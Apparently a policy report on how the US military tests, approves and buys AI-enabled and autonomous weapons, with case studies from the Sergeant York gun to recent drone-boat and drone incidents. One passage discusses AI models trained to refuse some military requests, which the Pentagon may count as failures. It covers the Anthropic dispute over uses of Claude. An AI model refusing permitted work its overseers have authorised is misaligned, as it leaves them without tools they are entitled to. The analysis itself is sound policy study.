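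Because the clause concerns capability, it is stricter than a promise to ask first. A company that can send release 15 directly to the drones has the capability to modify them, even if it has always waited for permission. A contract can only forbid the company to use that capability, but a technical lock could remove it. For example, the drone might install a release only if both the company and the government had digitally signed it.

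A remote off switch can also protect people. If the company discovered on a Sunday that release 15 attacked ambulances, disabling the drones would be the fastest remedy. The government should therefore control the switch and have someone on duty who can use it when the company calls.

The memorandum does not define "materially", and the White House's summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), omits the word. According to the summary, nobody may "disable, degrade, or modify" such a system without prior approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* (2026) describes the rule similarly. The clearer battery display in release 16 would need approval under the summary's wording, but probably not under the memorandum's.

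Counting changed weights would be a poor way to judge whether an update is material. Retraining can shift nearly every weight slightly and leave most decisions the same, while one new attack threshold can alter many decisions without changing any weights.

The model's overall score can also mislead. Suppose the buyer runs both releases on recordings of 1,000 ambulances. Release 14 wrongly flags 10 of them, all in fog, and Release 15 wrongly flags 10, all in snow. Both error rates are 1 percent, so a lawyer who looked only at the average would see no change. Yet the releases classify 20 ambulances differently, and a commander who kept the drones out of fog to avoid Release 14's errors would not prevent Release 15's errors in snow.

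A better contract would treat any retraining of the target-selection model as a material change unless a comparison of the old and new models, on recordings the company had never seen, showed almost no changed decisions in any condition. Nearly every retrained model would then need approval, because useful retraining always changes some decisions. Companies might object to this, but it is a reasonable requirement for a weapon.

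The value of an approval also depends on the evidence behind it. The clause does not specify which official must approve a change or what test results that official must see. An official could satisfy the clause by reading the company's one-page summary of release 15 and approving it the day it arrived, without learning how it handles ambulances.

The clause also doesn't cover neglect. If the enemy starts disguising its tanks and the company stops retraining the drone, the company has not obviously "degraded" it, so the buyer needs a separate contract term that requires continued support.

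Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the policies will become contract requirements. If only the offending company can repair the software, though, the threat to cancel is weak until the buyer has tested a replacement.

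### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over whether the company could prohibit the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for operating autonomous weapons. According to Toh and Ayoub, the dispute arose from the military's reported use of Claude in the US attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

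The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use", without limits set by company policy. The case for this position is that laws and the chain of command already govern what troops may do, and a commander cannot plan an operation around a supplier's possible objections. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. Toh and Ayoub share some of these concerns, warning that such surveillance conflicts with the Fourth Amendment and that automating lethal targeting without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war.

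Tests can resolve only one of Anthropic's two objections. They can show whether a model is reliable enough for a particular weapon, but not whether a government should watch its citizens. The Pentagon has the stronger claim to authority, since elected officials answer for military operations and a company does not. But a use can be lawful and still be beyond what the model can do. The company may also know more than the buyer about where its model fails, which is a good reason to require it to disclose those failures.

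The dispute also affects how testers score a trial. A restriction written only into a contract doesn't change the model's behavior. A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals may change with the next release. If a command program refuses to assign a drone to a target, the Pentagon may count that as a failure while the company counts it as a working safeguard. The contract should therefore list the refusals trained into the model, and before testing begins, the buyer should decide which ones it accepts. A later section covers the replacement of Anthropic's models in classified systems.

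### Companies' influence on the testing rules

Toh and Ayoub argue more broadly that industry leaders increasingly help set policy on how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the technology they profit from. A company that helped write the rules could favor tests its product already passes.

Industry figures reply that the existing rules are dangerous. Toh and Ayoub cite Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. There is also a practical reason to involve companies, since officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble getting access to technical experts, and rules written without such expertise could require useless tests.

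Toh and Ayoub are right to worry about who makes the final decision, but the buyer can still take some advice from companies. The maker of the loitering drone should explain how its model tends to fail and suggest ways to test it. The company should not choose the acceptable rate of attacks on ambulances or select the secret test images. The cuts to DOT&E make this division of responsibilities harder to maintain, because a smaller office has to rely more on what companies tell it.

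### Buying the drone wingmen and their software separately

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or drone wingmen, are the largest American attempt to avoid depending on one company for both an aircraft and the software that makes its decisions. In June 2026, General Atomics won a contract to produce the FQ-42A, and Anduril won one to produce the FQ-44A. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade.

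Each aircraft carries two main kinds of software. The aircraft's maker supplies "flight autonomy", which handles basic operations and keeps the aircraft safe in the air. "Mission autonomy" decides how to carry out a task after a pilot in a crewed aircraft gives basic directions. An Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* called it "essentially the pilot in the seat". The two exchange messages through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force published the interface's technical standard in July.

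Six companies can sell mission autonomy under a six-year contract. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to become the main supplier for the first aircraft, and the Air Force expects to choose by summer 2027. It can still order licenses from any of the six, and it plans a large comparison flight at the three-year point. If a company withdraws, these options protect the Air Force better than a contract clause would. But a replacement is ready only if the Air Force keeps testing it. Software that lost the competition in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2029, or have changed so much that the old test results no longer apply.

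The Air Force also pays a company its full license fee only if the company's software provides a combat capability that fits operators' needs and feedback, according to *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This gives companies a good incentive to make software that operators find useful but only a weak one to prevent rare errors, because an operator may fly with an autonomous wingman for a year without seeing the one situation in which it would attack a friendly aircraft.

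Because the Air Force owns the interface, it should be able to record every command that mission autonomy sends to the aircraft, even if it cannot read the company's source code. Such a record would show that the software ordered a turn toward another aircraft, but the Air Force would need the company's perception logs to learn that the software had misclassified an airliner as a bomber.

### What a swap leaves to retest

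Sources differ on how little testing a swap requires. Smith reports that the separation lets the Air Force update mission software without affecting airworthiness (the aircraft's fitness to fly safely). *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of official U.S. Air Force slides, says only that the interface "minimizes" such effects. The slides' claim is more credible, because mission software can still order a series of hard turns that the flight software has never had to handle.

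Airworthiness is also only part of the problem, because an aircraft can fly perfectly while attacking the wrong target. The slides do not list the tests that a swap requires, but the dependencies between the parts suggest which ones to repeat.

| Change | Evidence that probably still counts | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New mission software on the same aircraft | Engine and structural tests | Target selection, obedience to the pilot, lost-link behavior and unusual flight commands |
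| Same mission software on the other aircraft | Some tests of its tactical decisions | Anything that depends on speed, turning, fuel or sensors |
| New flight software | Target recognition on recorded sensor data | Takeoff, landing, stability and response to extreme commands |
| New version of the interface | Tests of each part that did not use the interface | Timing, lost messages and every combination in use |
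| New sensor or weapon | Tests of functions that use neither | Recognition, weapon release, weight and balance |

Two aircraft and three mission packages make six combinations. If every package had 26 releases a year, as the loitering drone does, testers would have 156 combinations to test each year, even if the flight software never changed. Choosing one main supplier would cut that to 52. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the public page for the interface, advertises swaps "in hours rather than months". Connecting the software may be that fast, but testers would still need just as many trials to show that the new software avoids friendly aircraft.

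The page also promotes sending new behavior to the whole fleet at once, which spreads a fault as quickly as a useful tactic. The Air Force would do better to send a new release to a few aircraft first and wait for the results, unless the old release is clearly more dangerous.

Separating the parts can also make it harder to assign blame. The aircraft's maker integrates the mission software, so Anduril has to make Shield AI's software work on its own aircraft while competing with Shield AI to supply that software. If Shield AI's software performed badly, the Air Force would need to know whether the fault lay in the software or in Anduril's integration. Recordings from the interface could help settle this, provided the Air Force holds its own copy.

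### What the flights have demonstrated

The interface has worked in several flights. In February 2026, a General Atomics prototype flew with software from Collins and carried out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours. On February 24, Anduril's prototype completed a set of test points with Shield AI's software, switched to Anduril's own in flight, and repeated them. *Northrop Grumman completes eighth mission autonomy test flight, proving mid-flight software swap* (McDonald, 2026) describes a three-hour flight in April in which another aircraft used software from three companies.

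The most informative part of the Anduril flight is that it repeated the same test points. Because the aircraft and day were the same, testers can attribute more of any difference in results to the mission software. The Air Force could make this a routine check by flying each new release and the previous one through the same points.

The tests have since become more demanding. The Air Force planned to use the wingmen in their first large exercise, Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). The October flight was the first in which an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). When Shield AI's software flew several wingmen in formation, it also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft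 fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

These demonstrations are real achievements, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Northrop Grumman's April flight was its eighth with mission autonomy on that test aircraft. Even eight flawless flights would rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence. The swaps show that different companies' software can operate the same aircraft, but not how often any package would choose a forbidden target.

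### The April 2026 crash

General Atomics used a remote pilot for its aircraft's first flight in August 2025, to collect better data and reduce risk, while Anduril planned to have software fly its aircraft from the first takeoff, with people supervising. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that the company believed this would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process.

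On April 6, 2026, a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. YFQ-42A flights resumed on May 20, after a joint review with the Air Force and a software correction. One crash is too little evidence to show that either company's approach to first flights was safer.

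Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase, said in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) that the response to the mishap supported the Air Force's decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. He has a good point, because losing an uncrewed prototype at a company airport is much better than discovering the same error in combat. Anduril's aircraft also kept flying during the pause, which is an advantage of having two suppliers.

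The Air Force awarded the production contracts on June 17, four weeks after General Atomics resumed flying. Helfrich said the crash had not influenced the choice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. That is defensible if the correction worked, but four weeks is a short time to learn whether it did, since, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, confidence in a fix comes only from running the corrected software.

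The error was apparently in the flight software, and updates to mission autonomy are not supposed to change that software. But an aircraft's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and releases weapons, and mission software can influence fuel use and weapons release. A mission software update might make the aircraft fly a longer route, or fire the missile under one wing and keep the other, putting it into a state the autopilot has never had to manage. Before approving such an update, testers should compare the combinations of fuel and weapons it can produce with those the aircraft has already flown.

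## What earlier troubled software purchases showed

The Pentagon ordered the drone wingmen into production after four weeks of flying, which was thin evidence, but it has bought other weapons with even less. In the early 1980s the US Army ordered 146 anti-aircraft guns before anyone had tried one in realistic battlefield conditions. The Patriot missile system, the F-35 fighter, an Army intelligence system and that gun are well documented because they ran into trouble, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how often such purchases fail. They are more useful for finding where officials lacked evidence about a system's behavior, or had it and went ahead anyway.

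### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was a tank chassis with twin 40-millimeter guns, a radar and a computer that controlled the guns. The Army wanted it to protect troops at the front from helicopters and attack aircraft, so the radar had to detect and classify targets correctly. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army planned to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion.

The plan resembled today's rapid buying routes. Two companies had 29 months to build prototypes with little government supervision, and they could give up any of 43 lower-priority requirements to save money. To limit the risk, the Army told them to use parts that already worked in other weapons. Ford Aerospace won in May 1981 with a design that left out night vision. The radar, gun and chassis were all mature, but combining them proved much harder than the Army had expected. This gives buyers reason to be cautious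 when a company cites the hours its software has run on other machines.

Ford's contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices. Each option came due on a calendar date, regardless of test results. A test in the winter of 1981–82 did not show that Ford had fixed all the faults from the competition. The Army still used the first option in May 1982 and the second in the next fiscal year, at target prices totaling about $789 million. GAO credited the fixed prices with controlling costs, but also found that they pressured officials to keep to the schedule, because waiting meant losing a good price.

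The Army gave Congress a flattering account of the testing. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles in a durability test. Testers fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. In its data sheet for Congress, the Army said only that testers had conducted fewer events than planned.

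In a development test that ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of 163 specifications, or 87 percent. Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant, and two of those involved identifying certain incoming objects. Connor had already listed target classification among the unmet requirements eight months earlier. A gun that misidentifies targets can fail at its main job while meeting most of its specifications. The loitering drone's buyer should likewise not let a high overall score make up for a failure with ambulances.

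Ford also gave the Army an unusually broad warranty, which required the company to correct, at no extra cost, any design that did not meet the specification in a controlled test. This protected the Army against failures of verification but not of validation, because the warranty did not cover how well the gun performed in realistic combat.

The first realistic test took place from April to June 1985. The Army would call the gun effective if friendly forces suffered 27 to 36 percent fewer losses to air attack than they did with the older Vulcan gun. Four groups of officials then assessed the same 51 half-hour trials:

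- The Army's experimentation center worried that 51 trials were too few and gave more weight to over 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft. It judged the gun ineffective.
- The Army's operational test agency removed trials in which it thought the aircraft posed no threat, and concluded that the gun met the standard. But it also found that the gun was ready for use no more than 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent.
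- Army headquarters judged the gun significantly better than the Vulcan, with some faults still to correct.
- DOT&E, then a new office, judged it ineffective and unsuitable for combat. Helicopters could stay beyond the gun's range and still hit the forces it was protecting.

The Pentagon later defended the more favorable Army assessments by pointing out that they used fuller data than the experimentation center had. Still, both ways of handling the small sample have problems. The 1,200 opportunities were not independent trials, because each half hour produced an average of more than 20. Removing trials after a test gives a weapon an extra chance to pass. The Army could have avoided much of the dispute by deciding before the test which trials would count and how many it needed.

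Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. By then the government had spent $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser*. Weinberger said stopping would save another $3 billion, The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986) describes scrap heaps of parts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

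The Army's haste was probably not the only problem. GAO points out that the Army used a similar plan for the Multiple Launch Rocket System and had it in service in just over six years, only four months late. The rocket launcher was a much simpler weapon that did not have to find individual targets or hit moving ones, and the Army scheduled a final operational test before full production. One comparison cannot prove much, but it suggests that an accelerated purchase is riskier when the weapon has to recognize its targets and realistic testing comes late.

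### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main job of Patriot batteries was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They did their main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

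Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 22, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. In April, another Patriot missile killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White in an F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. White was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one.

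The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed together:

1. The computer's rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, so they were very broad. The Tornado's descent toward its base fit them.
2. The Tornado's transponder, which answers coded radio queries to identify an aircraft as friendly, did not reply. Its power supply had probably failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit.
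3. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft nearby.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they fired.

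Some of these failures were connected. The inquiry thought the poor communications might also explain why the battery lacked the unencrypted code. A designer who counted the code and the wider picture as two independent protections would therefore have overestimated the safety they provided.

US Central Command's investigation concluded that the failed transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is true but incomplete, because transponders sometimes fail. A system that treats a missing signal as evidence of an enemy needs rules narrow enough to exclude a friendly aircraft on its way home. The British inquiry thought the rules should have covered only the threat from Iraq.

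Both investigations found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. A person approved the shot, but this added little protection because the crew had hardly any information beyond the computer's classification. The inquiry also noted that their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A buyer's test of human control should therefore include cases in which the software reports a wrong answer with high confidence, and should measure how often operators notice.

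The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed "very poorly." The board was not surprised, because many training exercises had revealed the same weakness. The military had gone to war without fixing it, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to do so.

The board also criticized how poorly the Patriot's design fit the war. The system was largely automatic, which makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to examine each target. But in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by friendly coalition aircraft. The loitering drone had the same problem on the road full of civilian vehicles.

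The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the area could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the true number was two million, the two wrongful shootdowns amount to one error per million observations. Testers would need about three million trials without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher. No live test could include that many trials, so it would have been better to limit the consequences of an error, for example with the safe return corridors that the board recommended for friendly aircraft.

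The board also called for better identification equipment, information sharing among air defense systems, and more operator control over the Patriot's main actions. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after takeoff and warning crews of any failure. The errors had killed three people and destroyed two aircraft, and several of these remedies were inexpensive.

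Today, the autonomy directive would probably exempt a Patriot battery in automatic operation from its senior reviews. The 2003 shootdowns are a strong argument for at least keeping the directive's testing rules for such weapons. The bill by Coons and Reed might not keep them.

### The F-35's software

New versions of the F-35's software break functions that used to work. The F-35 is a crewed fighter, but a buyer of frequently updated drones should worry about this problem most.

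The F-35 fighter's Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) upgrade replaces the main computers, the memory system and the cockpit displays. The first task, making the existing functions run on the new hardware, seemed modest. The hardware would later support additional weapons and sensors in a larger upgrade called Block 4. But the combination of existing functions and new hardware was so unstable that the Pentagon stopped accepting aircraft in July 2023. As many as 110 fighters went into storage before deliveries resumed a year later, according to the aviation news site The Aviationist (2026).

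The software was still unfinished when deliveries resumed. To make it more stable, the program had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. At first, Air Force pilots could use the new aircraft only for basic training flights. Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025) cites GAO's finding that the Pentagon resumed deliveries partly to avoid leaving more than 100 aircraft, worth about $9 billion, parked at the factory.

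There was a reasonable case for accepting F-35s before their software was finished. Pilots and mechanics could start learning the new equipment, and most of the fleet still had the older, working configuration. But the buyer also gave up much of its power to insist on finished software. *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024) reports that the Pentagon withheld $5 million per aircraft until the jets could fight. That was only about 6 percent of each jet's price of roughly $90 million.

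By the end of September 2025, 158 of the 812 F-35s delivered to US forces, or 19 percent, had the new hardware, and none of them could fly in combat. DOT&E also found that nobody had completed a dedicated operational test of the new configuration, because the program office had designated the configuration's first two software versions unsuitable for such a test.

Software for the older hardware was in trouble too. DOT&E compared its last three versions:

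| Version | Builds planned | Builds needed | First development flight | Planned release | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | August 2020 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | April 2021 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | December 2021 | March 2023 | None by September 2025 |

Version 30R07 came out on time only because it lacked some planned functions. Testers stopped operational testing of 30R08 in February 2024, citing critical faults and instability. During fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports on it, six in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing.

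The F-35 program had adopted "agile" development to deliver improvements in small, frequent steps, but each new build could also undo earlier work, so small changes are not automatically safer than large ones. Moving the loitering drone's recognition model to a new computer would be the same kind of change as TR-3, and the buyer should repeat the old tests even if the company added no new functions.

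The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which the Pentagon uses to track and manage F-35 maintenance, made these faults harder to count. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS cannot record these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing, so the fighter's official reliability figures understate the instability. DOT&E wants ALIS's upcoming replacement, ODIN, to log every restart. A drone has no pilot to report restarts, so its buyer should require automatic restart logging from the first release.

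The delays have been expensive. The TR-3 contract was worth $712 million in 2018, and the Pentagon is paying another $1.14 billion on top of that, according to The Edge Singapore. The same article quotes GAO's finding that the program office paid Lockheed Martin hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees while deliveries were getting later. AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* puts the whole Block 4 upgrade more than $6 billion over budget and at least five years late.

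GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time an F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. Corrosion and shortages of spare parts contributed, but Air Force officials also blamed the acceptance of aircraft with incomplete software for part of the 2025 decline. Those newer aircraft still could not fly in combat when GAO published its review in June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

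A hardware delay has created a similar problem. Lockheed has delivered six F-35Bs to the Marine Corps without radars because a new model is late, according to Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars*. The old radar does not fit the new airframe, so these jets need ballast in the nose to stay balanced.

In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed nevertheless agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* that Lockheed will put at least $7 billion of its own money into the program, but the deal still needs approval and funding from Congress. Congress could make part of the money depend on software passing an operational test, which would avoid the Sergeant York contract's mistake of tying purchases to dates.

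### The Army's intelligence system and Palantir's lawsuit

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) is the Army's main system for processing intelligence from many sensors and distributing it to units. For the second version, the Army wanted one contractor to design the data system, develop the software and integrate the parts. Palantir objected that Gotham, a product it already sold, could do the work or be adapted to do it.

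A 1994 law requires agencies to research the market first and to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable." According to Midpage's digest of the case, the Army conducted market studies and issued three requests for information to companies, and some of the analyses recommended combining commercial products with custom work. But the Army's July 2015 report concluded, without detailed analysis, that companies did not sell important parts of what it needed.

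GAO rejected Palantir's first protest in 2016, so Palantir sued in the Court of Federal Claims. One day later, the Army formally determined that the system was not a commercial item, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018). The court nevertheless permanently barred the Army from awarding a contract under that solicitation in November 2016, and an appeals court upheld the order in September 2018, according to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

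The decision strengthened the preference for commercial products because an agency can no longer safely dismiss them in a few sentences. It was the first appeals court ruling on a company's attempt to enforce that preference, according to Federal News Network. The judges required the Army to consider commercial products seriously before proceeding, but did not order it to buy Gotham.

The courts examined the Army's market research, not the performance of either system, so the lawsuit does not show that the better product won, although it is often described that way. The clearest harm was the delay of almost two years between the order and the appeal ruling. A short trial with ordinary intelligence analysts in 2015 could have given the Army better evidence for whichever choice it made.

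The ruling also covers only how an agency chooses what to buy. A commercial product still has to pass the tests that apply to its military use, and adapting it for that use may change its behavior. For the loitering drone, the law gives officials good reason to consider a finished product, but not to accept the company's own ambulance tests.

### Where the older systems are a poor guide

People wrote the Patriot's classification rules, so investigators could read them, compare them with Iraqi missiles and see that they were too broad. A drone's recognition model has no written list of rules, so engineers could not find and delete a faulty one. Most of the targeting and control software in these older systems also used explicit rules, so its record provides little evidence of how often retraining causes new mistakes.

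The older systems also changed slowly. Version 30R08 of the F-35 software spent more than 45 months in development and testing without reaching ordinary units. The loitering drone's maker would issue about 97 releases in that time. The Sergeant York's three-month operational test covered the gun that Ford was then producing, but six new releases would come out during a three-month test of the drone. With frequent updates, a vendor can fix a known fault in weeks instead of years, but testers have much less time to find out what the latest update has broken.

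Buyers of small drones also have less financial excuse for accepting unfinished software just to keep a production line moving. The Pentagon was reluctant to leave $9 billion of fighters in storage, but it could store a few thousand cheap drones for a month at little cost if troops did not urgently need them.

The Defense Science Board proposed more operator control, which is harder to apply to the newer weapons. A Patriot crew sits beside its equipment and can wait to check a target again, but a loitering drone may have lost its radio link by the time it detects a target. More operator training would not help in that case.

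## How the newer companies' systems have performed

The newer companies' products have a much shorter record than the F-35 or the Patriot, and that record is harder to check. Auditors and official inquiries documented the older systems' failures in detail, but most of what outsiders know about the newer systems comes from leaked documents, unnamed officials and the companies' own statements.

### Drone boats off California

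Three incidents in 2025 disrupted the Navy's tests of small uncrewed boats. In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran Anduril's Lattice software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen went idle because they had not followed their instructions. Crews towed boats to shore until 9 the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which excerpts the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes four sailors who blamed Anduril for misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately.

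The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, a summary of the company's blog post. Stopping is often a sensible response to an instruction the software cannot accept, but a dozen drifting boats endanger everyone else on the water, a problem that a test of one boat would not have revealed.

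On June 23, a towboat was pulling a GARC, an uncrewed 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies, out of a harbor. The GARC suddenly accelerated, capsized the towboat and threw its captain into the water. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock on the GARC's autonomy mode. The autonomy software, made by L3Harris, required the GARC to stay 80 meters from every other object, including the towboat it was tied to. The GARC later turned back toward the overturned boat, and another captain had to put his own vessel in the way.

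In its statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy mentioned only an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Afterward, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clear display of their current mode. These are good fixes for the operator's mistake, but they don't explain why the boat turned back. The 80-meter rule, though sensible at sea, was dangerous on a tow line, so testers should have tried switching on the autonomy mode in the harbor.

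In July, one boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive reported that the stalled boat was apparently a Saronic Corsair and that the other was a GARC. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July incidents both came from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell what they changed after the collision.

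L3Harris is an established contractor, so these incidents are poor evidence that newer companies write worse software. A year later, three Corsairs took part in the strikes on Bandar Abbas.

### Anduril's drones and interceptor

In November 2025, an Air Force plane released an Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry munitions, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone fell 8,000 feet and hit the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes, but Reuters could not determine how often Altius flights fail. Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results of those flights.

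Anduril's blog post describes a software fault that made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew successfully two days later. That fault does not obviously explain a fall from 8,000 feet. The Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the same day as the Air Force demonstration, so the crashes are very unlikely to have influenced the decision to buy.

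Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost drones, which are small helicopters, to Ukraine early in the war, and they struggled against Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could ruin a flight plan. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. The company delivered a redesigned version, the Ghost X, in December 2023.

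One of Anduril's Ghost X drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The company says that one Army brigade flew nearly 400 Ghost X sorties and performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without the drone. A buyer cannot use that percentage without knowing what the Army measured. An Army spokesman praised the drone more cautiously and said it needed better power management in extreme cold.

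The Wall Street Journal also reported that a test of an Anduril interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Luckey replied by comparing the burned area with the size of the test site and with fires at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* describes another incident, in which a nail damaged the engine of Anduril's drone wingman during a ground test. Both incidents cost money, but neither is evidence of whether the software picks the right targets.

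The best result for Altius came in September 2026, when the armed Altius-600M reportedly hit every target in live-fire tests at sea in Taiwan. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, gives a hit rate of 100 percent but not the number of shots, which determines how strong the evidence is. At 95 percent confidence, four hits in four shots would rule out only true hit rates below 47 percent, and ten in ten would rule out only those below 74 percent.

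### Shield AI's V-BAT

Shield AI's V-BAT is a surveillance drone that takes off and lands vertically, sometimes with people close to its propeller. In April 2024, one began to tip over while the US Navy was recovering it. A sailor grabbed it, and the propeller partly severed three of the sailor's fingers. The Navy grounded its V-BATs for two weeks and found that Shield AI's preflight briefing "lacked sufficient emergency procedures", according to the website Live in the Future. DroneXL (2026) reports that Shield AI added new landing gear and warning stickers, and modified the drone so that it could launch and land without a person's help.

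On May 12, 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two of a Romanian Navy official's fingers and fractured a third on a boat off Texas. Shield AI told Reuters (2026) that the cause was a violation of safety procedures, not a product defect, but did not specify the violation. Romania's defense ministry said it was too early to assign fault.

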